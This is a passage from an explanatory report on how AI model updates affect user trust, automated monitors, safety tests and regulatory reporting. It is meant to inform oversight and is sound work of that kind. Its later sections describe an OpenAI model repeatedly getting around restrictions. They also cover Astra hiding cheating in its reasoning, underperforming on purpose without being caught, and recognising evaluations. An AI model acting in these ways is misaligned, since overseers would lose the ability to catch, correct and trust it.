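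The penalty is harder to transfer. It requires a correct answer for every example and access to training, which most customers of a commercial model lack. When output is open-ended, its correctness depends on who is using it. For example, GPT-4's new formatting marks caused errors for programs that ran its code directly but not for people who copied the code by hand. A developer would have to choose which users' previously correct outputs to preserve.

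### When the AI changes partway through

In one chess experiment, people adjusted only partly to a large drop in the quality of an AI's advice, even though such a drop should be easier to notice than a few new errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the experiment, in which 100 people chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 trials and 20% of the time in the last ten. In the ten trials before the change, 70% of this group's final choices were good moves. The figure fell to 21% in the next five trials and rose to 33% in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline.

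The 21% is close to the AI's own success rate, as it would be if participants had simply followed the AI. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to use as a baseline, only 8% got back to at least 90% of that baseline by the end. Ten trials is a short time to recover. But few real updates turn an adviser that is usually right into one that is usually wrong, and even after such a large change, the AI still misled people for several rounds.

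People can also miss unannounced improvements. Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits using facial recognition. Each person did eight searches, and each search randomly used either a model from 2017 or a better one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as before. They were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20, but seeing both counts when they compared two searches did not help participants. The random switching made the task harder than spotting an ordinary update, which stays in place.

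Participants could not tell that the model had changed, but they still responded to the better output. They rated the newer model as more accurate (34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). They also found 63% of the correct matches in its results, against 56% with the older model. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their measure leaves out any match that a model never retrieved. In their own benchmark, the older model retrieved 54% of the matches and the newer one 76%. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests, very roughly, a considerable gain, from 30% of all matches found with the older model to 48% with the newer one.

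The chess players lost and the photo searchers gained partly because the chess AI changed for the worse and the face-matching model for the better. The tasks also differ in how easily a user can check the AI's output. A face-matching model only proposes candidates, and the user compares each one with the original photograph. Marvin's players could not judge the objects at all, so they had to rely entirely on their beliefs about Marvin. A reviewer most needs an accurate picture of an agent when its work is slow or difficult to check.

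### Do notices help?

Evidence is thin on whether telling people about an update helps them adjust. Mohanty and colleagues also ran a two-week diary study with ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs. The site had told them that a new model was available, without describing it, and they could switch between the new model and the old one. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for the remaining 19. They also developed theories about how the models differed. One suspected that the new model read text in the images, and another felt that the old model was slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results. The notice made users look for differences, but they had to guess what those were, and the study did not measure whether they identified more soldiers as a result.

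*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment on what to show people alongside a notice. The 280 participants trained an agent in a simple computer game, where it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the system offered a new version that best matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers warned them beforehand that an update could make the agent worse.

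One group watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, and another watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards, the first group correctly rejected it 42.0% of the time, against 72.7% for the second. The first group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, despite the warning. They may have been relying on the evidence they had rather than trusting updates blindly, since a new version could do better on the board they saw and worse elsewhere. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking users whether a demonstration helped would not have revealed the difference.

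The method needs scores to find the board where the difference in scores is largest, but a system that has the scores could simply tell the user which version is better. A software company usually has no such scores for its coding agent. It could still run the old and new agents on the same tasks and show the reviewer the tasks where their code differs most, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

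A further 69 participants received only a text notice that the agent had changed. They ended up with worse agents than the group that saw the most revealing boards (an average score of 8.11 against 9.77), but they could not act on the notice because the system adopted every update automatically. None of these experiments compares people who received a notice with people who faced the same update without one, so they do not measure the effect of a notice. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier research in which a plain notice of an update helped to restore trust after an AI had failed, and other research in which people often kept their trust through updates that made performance worse. If both findings hold, a bare notice could increase overtrust, because it may restore trust whether or not the update fixed the failure.

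### Learning an AI that stays the same

People who know that an AI has changed still have to learn what the new version is like. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how quickly people learn what an AI's confidence means, giving 200 people 50 trials in which to do so. In each trial, participants watched moving dots for a second and saw the AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the relation between its confidence and its accuracy varied.

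| The AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Most people corrected for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but many failed to adjust when the confidence signal was reversed. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

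Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short model. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the chance, in the participant's mind, that the AI is right. Then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the participant's baseline trust, and *w* is the weight they give the AI's stated confidence. A participant who takes that confidence at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between what the participant expected and what happened. Li and Steyvers estimate average starting values of *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, which means that participants began by trusting the AI too much when it expressed doubt. A typical participant read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as about 29%.

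In the reversed condition, successful learners ended with a strongly negative *w* of about −2.2. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped using the confidence figure, although it would have been very informative if they had read it in reverse. This is closer to undertrust than to continued trust in the figure. It also suggests that after an update, people may find it easier to discard a signal whose meaning has changed than to learn the new meaning.

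These learners had good conditions, because right and wrong answers came with clearly different confidence levels and every trial ended with the truth. With less helpful feedback, people's stated beliefs may barely change. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. Their reports did not change in 67.3% of trials. When reports did change, they changed by about as much as a standard statistical benchmark would suggest, though Biswas and colleagues caution that this comparison selects only the reports that changed.

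People may take new evidence into account and still report the same belief. The benchmark treats a prior belief as if it rested on a certain number of past observations. If someone believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as ten observations would justify, one more success should raise that belief to 9/11, or 82%, and one failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% would report no change after the success. Participants changed their reports more often when the outcome was further from what they expected. If people already trust an AI, its failures should therefore change their beliefs more than its successes do, as long as they find out about the failures.

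People may hardly learn how reliable an AI system is when they do not find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the first experiment, all 123 students found out the correct answer after each discussion. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with students, it changed their minds 56% of the time in the first discussion and 35% in the fourth. The always-right assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%.

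For the fifth discussion, the researchers picked a question on which the student was very unsure, and the assistant argued against the student's answer whether or not it was correct. Assistants that had been wrong in all four earlier discussions still persuaded 61% of students, compared with about 40% who might have switched by chance. Among students whose assistant had been right all four times and now argued for a wrong answer, 96% accepted it, which shows that a good record offers little protection once it no longer applies. However, this group had only 24 students, and their uncertainty made them easy to persuade.

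Later experiments removed the feedback. Across all four experiments, people who received feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. People without it followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real preference for bad advice. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so these rates probably overstate the influence of an ordinary assistant. Those instructions do not explain the contrast between the two groups, because both dealt with the same persuasive model. Only people who learned the correct answers could tell good assistants from bad ones.

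### From belief to reliance

An accurate belief about a system helps only if people act on it. The students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was wrong and 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it had still persuaded most of them in the last discussion. They filled in the survey after that discussion, so some may have formed these views too late to act on them.

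Two other findings support this. Liu reanalysed a study of logical reasoning with 249 participants, in which a tutorial gave people a more accurate view of their own performance. The tutorial made no measurable difference to how often they were right when the AI was wrong. In the portrait study, people who believed the model had changed scrolled through about two more results than usual but made no more comparisons and spent no more time. If the same holds at work, a reviewer could read a notice, agree that the agent is now worse at writing tests, and still skim them. How often she accepted the agent's tests would reveal this sooner than a questionnaire would.

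### Lay participants and trained operators

Nearly all of these participants were online workers or students, and many had used the AI for less than half an hour. Trained operators may adjust more easily because they can often judge the output themselves, which the assembly-line game prevented by design. But they may have years of experience with the old version, and a longer record can make them slower to change their minds, as with the auditors who pooled their results.

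Liu's comparison of two studies offers some evidence about professionals. In one, 244 members of the public made judgements about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases in their own field. The AI was wrong on five of the 24 cases in each study. On those five, both groups started out right about 51% of the time. After seeing the wrong advice, the public fell to 34% and the dermatology group to 44%. When the AI was right and the participant had started out wrong, the public switched to the right answer 31% of the time and the dermatology group 10% of the time. The tasks were too different to show that expertise made the dermatology group less responsive to both good and bad advice, but the result is a reason to expect more undertrust among trained operators than the experiments with lay people suggest.

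A company therefore could not use the 61% or the 42% from the lay results to predict how its own reviewers will behave. But the finding that people need feedback to tell a good assistant from a bad one should apply more widely, because expertise helps mainly by letting people produce some of that feedback themselves.

In the assembly-line game, players learned the result of every recommendation they accepted, but a reviewer learns only about the work she examines. The reviewer who still reads database changes line by line will soon see that the new agent writes them well, so she can correct her undertrust. She skims the tests because the old agent was good at them, and if the new one is worse, she may not find out until something breaks. Overtrust can last longer because it leads people to stop checking the work that would reveal it.

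## How well do automated monitors and tests keep up with the models they watch?

A reviewer who comes to trust an agent may stop checking some of its work. An automated monitor avoids this problem because it keeps checking every session as strictly as when it was first deployed. But unless it was built to learn during use, its process model also stays the same until a person retrains the monitor, rewrites its prompt or moves its threshold. The tests that developers run before releasing a model go out of date in much the same way.

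### Examples, thresholds and units of inspection

The coding company could build its monitor by training a classifier on commands that engineers have labelled harmless or harmful. It could also prompt a general language model with a description of the agent's job and a few examples of misconduct. Either way, the examples come from agents that existed when someone collected them, so the monitor will probably work best on misconduct like theirs.

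The threshold of 70 depends on the old agent too, and on how many alerts the staff have time to read. The old agent ran 10,000 commands a day and one in a thousand raised an alert, so the staff had ten alerts a day to read. If the new agent's longer commands increase that to thirty and the staff raise the threshold to get back to ten, they will also let through some harmful commands that the old threshold would have stopped.

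A monitor may inspect one action at a time or a whole session. If it scores each command separately, it can catch harm only if the harm is visible in a single command. It is also more likely to raise a false alarm in longer sessions. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands, independently of one another, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of harmless sessions with 20 commands and 63% of those with 1,000.

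The speed of monitoring matters for similar reasons. Carlucci and colleagues question whether several published safeguards are adequate, including monitoring with a 30-minute delay, because agents act so fast. An agent that runs two commands a minute will have run 60 before such a monitor raises an alert, and one that runs twenty a minute will have run 600.

### Fewer alerts and more misses

Suppose an agent works through 10,000 sessions a month and breaks a rule in 10 of them. The monitor catches 90% of these violations. After an update, the agent still breaks rules at the same rate, but the monitor catches only 60% of the violations.

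| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts | 9 | 6 |
| Misses | 1 | 4 |

Alerts have fallen by a third, which a safety committee could easily take for progress, but misses have quadrupled. The committee can't tell from the alert count alone whether the system has improved, because it would also expect six alerts if violations had fallen to 6.7 and the monitor still caught 90% of them.

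False alarms make the count even harder to read. The expected number of alerts is

*A* = *rV* + *f*(*N* − *V*),

where *N* is the number of sessions, *V* the number with violations, *r* the share of violations that the monitor catches (its recall) and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. If *f* was 0.1% before the update, the company got about 19 alerts a month, 10 of them false. If the new model's unfamiliar style raises *f* to 0.13%, the company will again get about 19 alerts, and the monthly total will give no hint that anything has changed. Staff who investigate every alert can remove the false ones, but they are still left with *rV*, the product of two numbers they don't know.

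Engineers could look for misses by reading sessions that raised no alert. With 4 misses among 9,994 such sessions, they would have to read about 5,300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing the monitor on known violations takes much less work. Engineers can set up tasks in an isolated environment where the agent is likely to break a rule, or instruct it to break one, and count how many violations the monitor catches. A test with 100 violations can easily distinguish a monitor that catches 60 from one that catches 90. But the violations have to come from the new model. If the engineers reuse saved sessions from the old model, the monitor will catch 90% of them again, because neither the sessions nor the monitor has changed. Violations that a model commits on instruction may also look different from those it commits unprompted.

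### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this sort of decline in judges that looked for correct answers rather than misconduct. Each judge was a language model that picked the better of two answers to a question. The researchers divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. They paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so each comparison had a correct verdict. Then they trained three judge models, using three training methods, on the weak group's answers and tested them on the strong group's.

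On the maths problems, every judge was less accurate with the strong group's answers than with the weak group's, whichever training method the researchers used. This could happen even if the judges were up to date, because a strong model's wrong answers may be more plausible and fool any judge. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained judges on the strong group's answers, and these did better on strong answers than the judges trained on weak ones. In an invented example, a judge trained on weak answers is right 80% of the time on weak answers and 70% on strong ones, while a judge trained on strong answers is right 75% of the time on strong ones. Outdated training then accounts for five points of the ten-point fall, which retraining can recover, and the harder material accounts for the other five.

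Retraining did little to reduce the judges' accuracy on older models. Judges trained on strong answers assessed weak answers about as well as judges trained on weak answers did, and sometimes better. All the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, which suggests that a monitor could also become less accurate when staff give an unchanged agent new kinds of work.

The strong group contains larger models as well as newer ones, and its success rate is about twice the weak group's, a bigger jump than many updates bring. The size of the decline is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from one release to the next. The direction is more informative, since it was the same for all three judges and all three methods.

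### Tests that become too easy

A test suite reflects its designers' assumptions about how capable a model is. Its tasks have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Once a model passes nearly every task, a better model can hardly score higher, and evaluators call the suite saturated.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model that OpenAI released in September, reports that OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the ones it is supposed to follow. Some of OpenAI's older tests of responses to harmful requests had also become too easy, so it had introduced harder ones built around cases that its existing models handled badly.

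Building a test from requests that an older model mishandled favours newer models. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. On such a test, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, though neither is safer overall. Similarly, OpenAI says it expected its two previous models to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. It also warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since its policies, graders and datasets change. A committee comparing two reports could therefore mistake the effect of a new grader for a change in model behaviour.

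A test also loses value if a model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in the card, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Given how often Astra mentioned being evaluated, and with three days of testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

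### The ceiling of METR's task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reported the same difficulty with its widely shared measure of ability. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a table that it updates from time to time, professionals work through tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

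*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit that model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives it an even chance, which is where *a* = *b* log *t*. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

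To find that point reliably, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If a model solves almost everything, a handful of the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the suite saturated. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The model's actual horizon could be well above 16 hours.

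Even below the ceiling, the trend in these measurements is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A governance rule such as "add safeguards once a model can do a day's work" depends on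 the level of the horizon, which is less certain than the trend.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

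A suite that is too easy for a model can still overstate what the model can do at work. Most of METR's older tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that such benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can finish. METR says that models do worse on messier tasks, and a January note by METR (2026) estimates that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If the coding company relied on such a suite, it might therefore underestimate how well the agent can find security flaws, which a program can check, and overestimate the agent's judgement about which feature to build.

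### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI found that both its tests and its monitoring had fallen behind a new model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored use inside the company and saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes got round the restriction.

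A test built for shorter tasks can easily miss this. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 0.5% chance of success. A model that stops after ten attempts has about a 5% chance of getting past it, while one that makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may learn from its failures or run out of new approaches. But evaluators who stop the test after ten attempts will greatly overestimate how well the restriction holds against a model that can make hundreds.

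A related weakness in the monitoring was that many controls on AI assistants judge one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In one case, the model openly stated, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was working around a control, but a control that checks single actions makes little use of such statements.

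OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviewed the whole session as it developed and could pause the work and alert the user, who could let it continue if the alarm was false. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

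Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved and let it act again with the new safeguards in place. This is a better test than showing the monitor saved sessions because the model could respond to the safeguards, though it did not always try the same thing again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention since.

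The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards work better on known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the cases came from the same period of use whose failures had guided the redesign. The set was also small. Even if OpenAI had replayed 20 independent cases without a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). "Low severity" partly reflects luck, since one missed command could have shut down many running programs if it had not timed out. The good record since access returned also depends on what the new monitoring can detect.

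Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the account but made a similar objection. He saw no explanation of why the old system had caught the behaviour only after the fact, or of how the new one would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated. He also thought OpenAI had mostly got better at catching the attempts without removing the model's inclination to make them. OpenAI did train the model to behave better, so the dispute is about how much that training achieved. The replay can't settle it because OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught, not how often the model tried. OpenAI accepts the more general point that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and concludes that a developer needs limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

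### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions. They depend on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what that reasoning contains.

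OpenAI tested this by having a monitor answer questions about what each model had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model reading a newer one. It received either the reasoning, the actions or the full session. OpenAI's score combined the share of real cases the monitor detected with the share of innocent cases it cleared, so a monitor could not do well by flagging everything.

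The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether it was given the reasoning alone or the full session. It did better on Astra than on Sol when it was given only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. On most tasks, the gap narrowed or closed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

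On coding tasks that the models could complete only by cheating, the gap also largely closed when their reasoning was longer, but Astra remained harder to monitor when both models' reasoning was equally short. Sol tended to write plainly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code tidying. OpenAI attributes most of this remaining gap to the monitor's threshold for treating reasoning as suspicious, and only part of it to Astra's milder wording. This closely resembles the coding company's problem, in that a threshold that separated cheating from honest work in one model's reasoning worked less well on the next model's.

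Other measurements suggest that the change is large. OpenAI gave the models instructions for writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, using its own test, found 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for Sol. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. However, it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

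A separate group found much the same. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour for tasks done without written reasoning, because Astra came close to saturating the group's test suite. The group's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The falling-alerts problem arises in the tests for misconduct. OpenAI simulated both models on 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions, and a monitor that judges the chain of thought flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misconduct, Sol had about 81 real cases, and if Astra had just as many, the monitor caught only 42% of them. Such a large drop in recall would be surprising, but the monitorability results make some drop likely.

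Evidence that relies less on reading Astra's reasoning also favours Astra. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised transactions. With the instructions that users get by default, these occurred 3.0% of the time with Astra and 8.0% with Sol. At least part of the improvement is therefore probably real, but 53% fewer flags doesn't necessarily mean 53% less misconduct.

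OpenAI says Astra was safe enough to release because it is better aligned, and that the worst monitoring results came from tests in which it told the model to evade detection. It also says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. Its chief scientist said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decline was not entirely unexpected. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

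Customers who monitor Astra from outside may have even less to read. The AI Security Institute received summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cybersecurity sessions. A monitor that relied on those summaries could have had no input for most of such a session.

### When the monitor is updated too

A monitor that is itself an AI model will also be updated and retired, and replacing it can be as confusing as replacing the agent. Suppose engineers collect 100 known violations from each version of the coding agent and run two versions of the monitor on them.

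| Violations caught out of 100 | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 90 | 60 |
| New monitor | 95 | 80 |

The new monitor is better with both agents. But if the company replaces the agent and the monitor on the same day and compares only before and after, it will see the catch rate fall from 90% to 80% and may blame the new monitor. If it replaces the agent in July and the monitor in September, alerts will rise in September from 6 to 8 per 10,000 sessions although the agent has not changed. A committee that mistook the July fall in alerts for progress would probably mistake the September rise for a setback. Running the new monitor on the old agent's saved sessions fills in the missing cell of the table and separates the effects of the two changes.

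Developers can build monitors from stronger models too, so monitors may improve with each release as much as the models they watch. Some evidence supports this. The judges that Singh and colleagues retrained recovered accuracy on strong models' answers, and OpenAI's session-level monitor caught cases that the earlier controls had missed. OpenAI also measured the drop for Astra with an older monitor reading a newer model, so a stronger monitor might close part of the gap. The newest model would be the strongest monitor available, but it might share the blind spots of the agent it watches, especially if both run on the same checkpoint.

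Whether better monitors can keep up depends largely on whether they receive the evidence. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its simulated systems and hide the sabotage, Astra almost never got past a monitor that received the whole session. OpenAI had set that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage its highest priority, which alerts the security team at once. Better judgement or a better threshold could help in this case, because the session contains evidence of the sabotage.

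A stronger monitor has much less evidence to use when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the model's actions look the same as honest failure and only its reasoning could reveal the intention. OpenAI told both Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably, and it is looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

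Test suites also still depend on people to notice when a test has become too easy and write a harder one. As part of its November evaluations, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, but its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

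## How do boards, regulators and outside evaluators learn that a model has changed?

Boards, regulators and outside evaluators learn that a model has changed when someone sends them a document or gives them a model to test, so someone else has usually already decided whether the change was worth reporting.

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards it has. Some also publish risk reports, which assess their models and safeguards together. Regulators learn what went wrong from incident notices. Auditors check whether a developer has kept to its own rules, and outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test the models themselves. Some of these documents follow a release or an accident, and others are produced on a schedule. A report that depends on an event won't be written if nobody recognises the event, and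 a scheduled report can become outdated before the next one is due.

The imaginary coding company's committee gets less information than any regulator. The laws described below apply to the developers of the largest models, so they don't require anyone to report that the company has switched from gpt-5.2-codex to gpt-5.5. The committee still depends on the engineer to mention the switch.

### What counts as a change

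The European Union has the most detailed rule of those compared here. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. One chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. By the time such a model goes on the market, a developer that has signed up must give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable.

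The developer has to update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples cover most of the ways a system can change, including further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and changes in how people use the model. Serious incidents and near misses also count, as do developments that cast doubt on the original tests.

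When a developer deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update, so customers could in principle be using the changed model for a week before the regulator reads about it. The wait can be up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay.

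CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, believes the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and would improve safety if developers adopt it widely. Wide adoption is not guaranteed, because the code is voluntary.

American state laws have a simpler trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they give outsiders access to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

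SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger in almost the same words. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version that preceded final passage.

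There is a case for letting developers define what counts as a substantial modification, because legislators can't predict which modifications will matter in two years and the developer knows most about its own model. The developer also can't change the definition quietly, because it has to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. But if the developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of small updates may never count as substantial. Suppose a framework counts a modification as substantial if it improves some dangerous ability by at least 50%. Five updates that each improve the ability by 15% would double it without requiring a report.

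The EU code partly prevents this. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, so all five updates are counted together. The others cover developers releasing a more capable model within a month, and models that meet the code's criteria for being at least about as safe as one already assessed.

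| Rule | What requires a report | When and to whom | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Anything that materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Assessment done before release for deliberate changes; AI Office gets access within five business days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report by the time of release | 15 days |
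| New York RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report by the time of release | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Public report by the time of release | 72 hours |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York requires a developer to report if it has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends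 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, WSGR Data Advisor reports.

### Models that nobody outside has used

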